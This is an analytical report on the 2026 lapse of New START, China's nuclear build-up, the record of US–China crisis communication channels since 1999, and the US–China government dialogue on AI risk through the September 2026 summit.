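Russia's suspension of New START ended the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, but both countries said they were still observing its limits. Those limits expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so any later cap needed a new agreement. President Donald Trump wanted that agreement to include China, whose arsenal had roughly tripled since 2020 by American estimates. This growth did not violate New START, which China had never signed, but many in Washington now saw a cap shared only with Russia as a disadvantage for the United States.

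### How fast China's arsenal has grown

China has never disclosed how many warheads it has. The US Defense Department put the number in the low 200s in 2020, above 400 in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists estimate about 620 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, up from 600 in their 2025 edition and 500 in the 2024 one. They rely on satellite photographs, military parades and government statements, including some from the Pentagon, so the two sets of estimates are not fully independent.

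The growth of China's nuclear stockpile seems to have slowed. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that warhead production had slowed, but the Pentagon still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from 620 in January 2026, China would have to add about 95 a year. On current estimates, it added about 20 in 2025. The Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 projection of about 1,500 by 2035. Kristensen and colleagues point out that both projections appear to extend earlier growth in a straight line.

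China may have enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but it would have to produce more to go far beyond that. Two new reactors at Xiapu could supply the plutonium, though China insists that they are for civilian use. The reactors' first fuel came from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

American forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon estimated in 2020. Recent forecasts have been too low, according to General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate" (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*).

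China's missile silos are easier to count than its warheads. China has built three large silo fields in the north of the country and is finishing 30 more silos in the mountains of the east, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into the northern fields. But China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 were on launchers in January 2026.

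This makes it hard to fit China into a treaty like New START, which counted deployed warheads. China might have declared 34 under that treaty, while the United States and Russia were each allowed up to 1,550. If launchers were counted instead, China would rank among the largest nuclear powers. If whole stockpiles were counted, China would have about 620 warheads and the United States about 3,700, the estimate in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. Comparing stockpiles may be fairest, but no US–Russian treaty has limited warheads in storage, and inspectors have little experience of counting them.

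Chinese officials call American accounts of the build-up exaggerated, though they have barely acknowledged the silo fields. China may simply want to be sure it could strike back after an attack, particularly as the United States plans larger missile defences. Some American commanders believe China wants to match the US arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that it will, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current US stockpile.

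### What a cap of 1,550 can cover

Suppose a government with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads plans to destroy two rivals' nuclear forces on the ground. It aims two warheads at each missile silo, in case one fails, and one at each other military target, such as an airfield or submarine port. It also holds 400 in reserve. Rival A has 250 silos and 300 other targets. Rival B has 100 other targets and expands from 20 silos to 350. These figures are hypothetical, though B builds roughly as many new silos as China has.

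| Warheads needed | Rival A alone | A, and B with 20 silos | A, and B with 350 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| For silos, two each | 500 | 540 | 1,200 |
| For other military targets | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| In reserve | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,340 | 2,000 |
| Compared with 1,550 | 350 spare | 210 spare | 450 short |

While B's arsenal is small, the cap is high enough to cover both rivals. Once B has 350 silos, the cap is 450 warheads too low, even though A has kept all its promises. B doesn't need to fill the silos, because a cautious planner who can't tell which are empty will target them all. At two warheads per silo, that takes 700 warheads, more than China's entire stockpile.

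The United States could fill such a gap from its stored warheads if no treaty prevented it. But A cannot tell which of the extra 450 warheads are meant for B, so A may want 450 more of its own. B would then face larger forces on both sides and have a reason to build faster. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, warned of such a three-way build-up when New START expired.

A government that wants only to deter an attack needs far fewer warheads. Suppose 600 of its 1,550 warheads would survive a surprise attack, mostly on submarines at sea, and it wants to be able to land 200 on each rival. It needs 200 surviving warheads for A alone and 400 for A and B together, however many silos B builds. B could change this by learning to find the submarines or by building strong missile defences, but not just by adding warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's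 Next?* (2026) takes this view, describing the existing American force as more than enough to deter "any and all adversaries". Even Jake Sullivan, who had tied future limits with Russia to the size of China's forces, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined.

Supporters of a larger force answer that the United States also has to plan for deterrence failing. American policy rules out deliberately targeting civilians, so planners look to military targets, and there are more of those when a rival builds silos. Supporters also worry that China or Russia might attack while the United States was fighting the other. But silos are poor targets for retaliation because many of their missiles may already have been launched, and a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. The Chinese build-up is therefore a stronger reason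 to add warheads for limiting damage in a nuclear war than for preventing one.

### Inviting China, then Britain and France

Trump tried to bring China into arms control during his first term. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the US envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags, although China had already said it would not come. In July its chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. By the autumn Washington had put off including China until a later treaty and was asking only Russia for a freeze on warheads.

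China has kept to much the same position. In February 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated that the United States and Russia had "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). China has an interest in this argument while it is still building up its arsenal. It also has more to fear from inspections than the United States or Russia. A small arsenal survives partly because enemies don't know where all of it is. Inspections that Russia could tolerate, with about 2,600 strategic warheads, might reveal enough to put China's whole force at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, an agreement could meet the security requirement for Russia but not for China.

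Russia has not pressed China to join. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia likes the Chinese build-up because it helps Russia against the United States. Moscow instead argues that any wider treaty should include Britain and France, which together have roughly 500 warheads, as Isachenkov (2026) reports in *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing its numbers. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would expand its arsenal, according to The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world*. Russia signed New START without either country, so the demand is partly a bargaining move, but British and French plans have since strengthened the case for it.

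No treaty could satisfy both governments if the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, Britain and France combined. If Russia started with 1,550, the United States would want 2,170, to match Russia's warheads plus China's 620. Russia would then want 2,670, to match the American total plus the 500 held by Britain and France, and the United States would want 3,290. Each full round would add 1,120 warheads to each country's target, and the targets would keep rising until one country accepted fewer warheads than its rivals had combined.

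The naval powers faced a similar problem in 1930. The London Naval Treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but not those of France or Italy. Article 21 let a party exceed its limits if it thought shipbuilding by an outsider threatened its security, and the other parties could then increase their own fleets in proportion. Such a clause can keep a treaty in force while an outsider grows, but it makes the limits less certain.

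### The last months of New START

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. The offer did not include inspections. Trump called it a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times that China should be part of a new treaty but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese".

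American policy was still unclear in the treaty's last days. On 4 February Secretary of State Marco Rubio said true arms control was impossible without China. The next day, as the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials, in Abu Dhabi for other talks, had discussed informally observing the limits for six months while they began negotiations. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

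Also on 5 February, Trump rejected an extension on social media. He called New START "badly negotiated", said it was "being grossly violated", and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". When asked about the six-month understanding on 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said "I know of no such agreement" and added that the decision was still Trump's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The Abu Dhabi meeting restored high-level contact between the two armed forces, which had stopped in 2021.

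Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Without inspections, neither side can fully check whether the other is keeping to them, and a government that suspected the other of adding warheads could cite that as a reason to add its own. Outside analysts have lost information too. Kristensen and Korda note that they used to take official figures on both forces from the treaty declarations.

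Washington also complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva on 6 February that Russia's lead in these weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He said a new treaty should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address the growth of China's arsenal.

Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, thought China's growth was a reason to accept Putin's offer. On 3 February she warned senators that the United States should avoid having to deal with a Chinese build-up while Russia was rapidly loading more warheads onto its missiles. Her argument is strong for a single year, because even at the pace the Pentagon projects, China would add only about 100 warheads in that time, while Russia could add hundreds to missiles it already has. China's build-up explains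 why Washington wanted a different long-term treaty much better than it explains why Washington refused a pause while negotiating one. By making China's participation a condition, the Trump administration in effect gave Beijing a veto over a treaty between two other countries.

Russia also set conditions. In June Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Moscow had noticed American "signals" about discussing strategic stability, with or without other countries. But he said there was no such dialogue, and that resuming one required a change in American policy towards Russia, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In August the business daily Kommersant cited a source as saying that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. By September no negotiations had begun. Even if Washington had dropped its demand about China, Russia would still have tied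 arms control to the wider relationship.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The last point covers nuclear weapons, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The presidents agreed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

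They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention limits on their arsenals. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Much of the nuclear passage repeated earlier statements. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022 and added that they wanted progress towards a world without nuclear weapons, a goal missing from the Shenzhen text. The same five governments have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

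The declaration contains none of three modest steps that NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested the day before the summit. One was for the United States and China to start talks on an agreement to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, as each already does with Russia. The others were better US–Chinese crisis channels and a promise by all three countries to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

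Xi also issued his own statement calling for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, a long-standing Chinese position. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, or Xi may have been avoiding an argument with his guests.

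Trump's comments that morning suggest China had not dropped the condition. He told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will cut 2,000 of his own. "It's a hard thing to do for me," he said. If Trump described the exchange accurately, China was asking for less than it had in 2020. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile, nearly three times as many as China has now.

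Russian officials soon lowered expectations. On 20 November Ryabkov said there were no grounds to talk of starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, with the United States alone or with China as well, Kommersant reported. But he said the three-way summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. On 25 November Yuri Ushakov, a Putin aide, said diplomats would keep working on the issues raised in Shenzhen but had not scheduled any three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, the Associated Press reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

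The United States and China last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but in 2026 their officials met on the sidelines of other gatherings to discuss an American accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020. China calls the accusation groundless. The international organisation that monitors nuclear tests had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause from its data. On-site inspections might help, but they can begin only when the 1996 test ban treaty comes into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

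Kimball has proposed that all five governments freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would not require anyone to destroy a weapon. China would probably find it the hardest to accept, since it would have to stop expanding its arsenal before it had enough warheads to arm all of its hundreds of new silos.

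## How US–China channels behaved in crises, 1999–2024

China halted nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024, continuing a 25-year pattern. Since 1999, it had cut off or refused official contact at least seven times over American actions, most often concerning Taiwan. The United States cut contacts less often, but sometimes for longer. Most of the channels eventually reopened, but those meant for emergencies often failed during them.

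### Calls that went unanswered

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and said it had mistaken the building for a military supply office. A hotline had linked the two presidents for a year, but War on the Rocks reports that Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days.

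*U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a report for the US Congress, lists two decades of contacts between the two militaries. China suspended these contacts after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in May 1999 and barred American warships from Hong Kong until September. Some contact continued, and on 18 May, eleven days after the bombing, a Chinese delegation that included military officers toured an American air base to learn about air traffic control. Formal defence talks resumed in late January 2000.

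On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan island, where China held its 24 crew for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, should have been unusually well placed to help. As an admiral, he had commanded US forces in the Pacific during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, and he later told a Chinese officer, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number". But after the collision, neither the Chinese armed forces nor the foreign ministry would answer his calls at first.

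This time the Americans restricted contact. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, required case-by-case approval for military exchanges. Officers met in Guam that September to discuss how to avoid another collision, but the main defence talks did not resume until December 2002.

The United States proposed a separate military hotline in 2004, and China agreed to it in 2007. American and Chinese commanders first used it operationally in May 2008, to arrange relief flights after an earthquake in Sichuan. When Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, did not use it.

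The military line seems to have worked in autumn 2020. Beijing had misread a series of American actions as a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition*. American officials reportedly used the line to reassure China, according to Lawfare. But the two defence ministers did not speak between August 2020 and April 2022, although neither country had announced a suspension. One obstacle was that Washington wanted to talk to a more senior Chinese officer than the defence minister.

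### Taiwan, the balloon and the nuclear talks

China suspended some military exchanges in October 2008, when the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan, and restored them in February 2009. It again suspended some exchanges after another announcement in January 2010, and declined to host Defence Secretary Gates that year. Defence talks resumed in December 2010, although the United States had not agreed to stop selling arms to Taiwan. Gates visited Beijing in January 2011, shortly before President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington. Kan thinks China invited Gates partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu's trip.

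In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. A new dialogue on cybercrime replaced it in December 2015.

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight steps China took in response. China cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings. It suspended climate talks and law enforcement cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics.

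China restored these contacts at different speeds. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022. A year later they agreed to resume work on narcotics, and the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime safety meetings in April. The regional commanders did not speak until September 2024, 25 months after the visit.

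In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a visit to Beijing, and on 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between the defence ministers, but China refused (Liebermann, *China refused conversation with US defense secretary*). A spokesman for China's defence ministry said that the use of force against a civilian airship "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue (Mo 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*).

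RSIS (2023), published by a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a quick call could have prevented the crisis. An earlier call might have done so, but the call China refused came after the United States had shot down the Chinese balloon, so it could only have limited the damage. In June 2023 China also turned down a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers, citing American sanctions on its new minister, Li Shangfu. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke to Li's successor on 16 April 2024 (Robertson, 2024).

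The United States and China held nuclear arms control talks on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it would hold off on another round, saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The sales may have been only part of the reason, since a White House official was already urging Beijing in January 2024 to respond to American ideas on reducing risks, according to *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*.

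The military channels have since recovered. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). A Pentagon release carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) calls the meeting annual, but the group has held only four meetings in six years, the first in October 2020. Later in November, officers discussed maritime safety in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

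### How long the breaks lasted

| Shock | Who cut contact | Contact that marks the end | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | China | Defence talks, January 2000 | 9 |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | United States | Defence talks, December 2002 | 20 |
| Taiwan arms, October 2008 | China | Defence talks, February 2009 | 5 |
| Taiwan arms, January 2010 | China | Defence talks, December 2010 | 10 |
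| Hacking charges, May 2014 | China | New cybercrime dialogue, December 2015 | 18 |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | China | Defence talks, January 2024 | 17 |
| Balloon, February 2023 | China | Defence ministers' call, April 2024 | 14 |
| Taiwan arms, July 2024 | China | No new round of nuclear talks by December 2026 | Over 28 |

The seven breaks that ended lasted a median of 14 months. Counting the unfinished one, the median is about 15 and a half months.

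These figures depend heavily on what counts as a resumption. If the Guam meeting marks the end of the EP-3 break, that break lasted under 6 months instead of 20, and the median for the seven falls to 10 months. The break after Pelosi's visit lasted 3 months if measured by climate talks, or 25 months if measured by contact between regional commanders.

The list also leaves out shocks that did little damage. The United States announced another large arms package for Taiwan in September 2011, and the annual defence talks still went ahead that December. In September 2018 China postponed military talks over American sanctions on its arms-buying department, but the defence ministers met within a month. Including such cases would shorten the typical break in talks.

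Eight cases give only a rough idea of how long a break typically lasts. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the shortest break to the longest, from 5 months to more than 28. They are not independent, since the balloon appeared while China was still withholding the talks it had cancelled over Pelosi's visit. The recent breaks look longer than most of the early ones, but there are too few to establish a trend.

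After breaking off contact, China resumed it without getting the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan or flying reconnaissance missions near China's coast. In several cases, contact resumed shortly before or after a meeting between the two presidents, which suggests that it returned when the leaders wanted better relations.

### Safety equipment or a sign of good relations

American officials tend to see a military channel as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad. According to Kan, Pentagon official Michael Schiffer said in January 2011 that neither country should use military contacts as a reward or a punishment.

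Chinese officials often see channels with the United States as a product of good relations. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, told the military's newspaper in 2011 that Western militaries treat transparency as the basis for trust, while China's requires trust first. In 2021 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, applied similar reasoning to climate cooperation, warning American officials that this "oasis" could not survive for long if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

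China also objects to the purpose of the safety measures. *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, by the retired Chinese senior colonel Zhou Bo, describes two decades of frustrating military talks. The Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters, and the Chinese answered that the encounters in Chinese waters should stop. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that no guardrails could prevent a crash if the United States kept speeding down the wrong road.

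China's concern is that crisis channels will encourage the United States to take more risks. Suppose that American flights near China cause one collision every ten years, and that one collision in ten leads to fighting. The yearly chance of fighting is then 1%. If a hotline cuts the chance that a collision leads to fighting to one in fifty, the yearly risk falls to 0.2%. If the Americans feel safer and double their flights, it rises to 0.4%, still well below the original risk. They would have to fly five times as often to cancel the benefit. But China would face twice as many flights and collisions, and it wants fewer of both, so it could reject even a hotline that made war less likely. There is no good evidence that these channels have led to more American flights, but China can still worry that they will.

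Asia Society's *Beijing’s rejection of “guardrails” in relations with the United States* suggests two other explanations: taking a call would mean admitting there was a crisis, and officials are afraid to pick up the phone without clear approval from above. Fear of acting without approval could explain the delays of 2001, but it is less convincing for 2023, when the defence ministry publicly defended its refusal.

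China may also gain leverage by withholding military contacts. Some American critics cited by Kan believe it can do so because officials in Washington openly value these contacts so highly. After a meeting between the two defence ministers, Pacific Forum (2022) argued that another hotline would only create false hope. In 1999 and 2023 the problem was China's unwillingness to talk, which supports that warning.

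Soviet and American naval officers kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, whereas China cancelled the equivalent maritime meetings over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. One likely reason is that American and Soviet ships met in many seas, while most US–China encounters happen near China, so rules that make them safer also make it easier for the Americans to operate there. China's incentives may change as its navy sails further from home. In 2014 it sent a spy ship into the waters off Hawaii, outside the 12-mile limit, and approved a multinational code for unplanned encounters at sea that it had blocked two years earlier.

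### Breaks made in Washington

The United States has also restricted contacts to punish China. It suspended military exchanges after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 and did not resume them until the autumn of 1993, a longer break than any in the table. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise near Hawaii, citing China's military build-up in the South China Sea. Rumsfeld restricted contacts in 2001 because "it really wasn't business as usual", an explanation that resembles China's later complaints about the atmosphere.

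Some American restrictions have no connection with a crisis, such as a 1999 law that limits what Chinese officers may see of American military operations. The law's supporters worried that exchanges were helping China prepare for war while China showed its visitors little. Kan recounts that a Chinese airborne unit put on a highly scripted routine when the top American general visited in 1997.

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically allowed it. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the ban, cited spying and human rights. Congress has kept renewing it in spending laws, though later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies that the work poses no security risk. NASA could not easily have run the International Space Station without Russia, but it did not depend in the same way on China, which has since built its own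 space station.

### The cyber pledge

During Xi's state visit in September 2015, each government promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to benefit its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions, which gave China a reason to agree before the visit.

FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it believed to be based in China had dropped by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge probably reinforced it rather than started it. FireEye also cited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the publicity given to Chinese hacking and pressure from Washington as factors. The company could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may reflect a switch to methods that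 were harder to detect.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the terms of the pledge, and the following month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable", because neither country trusted the other to judge whether a theft was intended to help companies. By 2018 the two governments were also in a trade war, so China had less reason to restrain its hackers for the sake of the relationship.

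### The science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and their successors usually renewed it every five years. Joint research under the agreement included a study of about 250,000 Chinese women which showed that folic acid helps prevent serious birth defects. The agreement outlasted the embassy bombing, the EP-3 collision and the disputes over Taiwan. Unlike the military talks, it involved many laboratories and agencies that had their own work to protect, and China gained a great deal from access to American science.

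That benefit to China eventually became the main American objection. In 2023 Republican members of Congress urged the Biden administration to let the agreement lapse, arguing that it helped China's armed forces. One of their examples was a 2018 joint weather project that used instrumented balloons. The administration extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, while it negotiated changes, then let it lapse in August 2024.

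On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a new version of the US–China Science and Technology Agreement for five years, backdated to August. It covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. They kept scientific cooperation going by removing the subjects over which they compete most. The new version also has stronger rules on sharing data and protecting researchers, and new procedures for settling disputes and ending the agreement.

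## US–China government talks on AI risk, 2023 to December 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. These talks were separate from the two countries' science agreement, and that December the two governments removed AI from the agreement. After a 28-month gap, the talks resumed in September 2026 under the two countries' trade negotiators. That month, the two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

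### One meeting in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Two weeks earlier both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Biden and Xi agreed only that their officials should talk, although some news reports had predicted that they would promise to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons.

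The two governments took five months to arrange a meeting on AI, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken and foreign minister Wang Yi announced in Beijing in April 2024. The meeting was part of a five-point agreement that also covered military exchanges, drug control and maritime affairs, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster.

The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Beijing may have chosen a diplomat who handled relations with the United States to signal that it saw AI safety as one part of that relationship.

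Chip controls were the main obstacle. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and had tightened the rules a month before the Woodside summit. Before the Geneva meeting, an American official said these controls were "not up for negotiation". Afterwards, China's foreign ministry said it had objected sternly to the American restrictions, while the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

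China objected that the United States could not credibly ask for cooperation on safety while trying to stop Chinese companies from building advanced AI at all. American officials saw the chip controls as a security measure, because the same chips could help China's armed forces. Washington would have had to weaken the controls to satisfy Beijing, and it did not intend to do that for the sake of a dialogue.

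Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Geneva meeting as more about "setting up the table" than producing quick results. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls its outcomes modest. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025. The November 2024 US election probably contributed to the delay, since Chinese officials had little reason to negotiate with an administration that was about to leave.

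### A sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. China had been more reluctant, and two months before Lima it had declined to endorse a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul.

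The Lima statement required little of either country. Neither is known to have planned to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike, and the statement included no way to verify compliance. It also did not cover software that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets. If such software raised a false alarm and a president had ten minutes to respond, the statement would still be satisfied because a human would be making the decision.

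### Disuse, then Mythos

President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. That spring the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100%. In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce on export controls. The truce suspended both an American rule extending trade restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and new Chinese controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, but no talks followed. The AI dialogue had fallen into disuse, though neither government had cancelled it.

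In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it publicly. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their systems first. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed the danger with the heads of large American banks. Chinese companies use much of the same software but had no such head start.

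Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, asked whether Mythos was restarting the US–China dialogue. Mythos probably made AI a more urgent subject for the two governments, but no official account credits it with restarting the talks. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks about five weeks after Mythos was announced, and it gave both governments a concrete danger to discuss, since a flaw in widely used software exposes both countries. However, Trump's visit to Beijing had been in preparation since Busan, and China had already shown interest in cooperating on AI.

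Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that Trump and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, but he gave no date for it (gov.cn). Fudan University (2026) argued that the summit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, expressed less confidence in what the new channels would deliver.

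Reuters reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September, the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency (Quartz, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). Bessent later said American labs had to keep their lead. Each government could therefore tell its own public that it was negotiating from strength, which may have made the talks easier to accept.

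The timing, participants and agenda were still unsettled on 17 September, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Three days later Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they mainly discussed trade but also talked about AI. They discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the Geneva talks.

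The Geneva talks had been between diplomats and technology officials. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent were much closer to their presidents and already met regularly. But they also bargained over tariffs, so their AI talks could more easily become part of a trade dispute.

### Two texts from the September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages on AI side by side.

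| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

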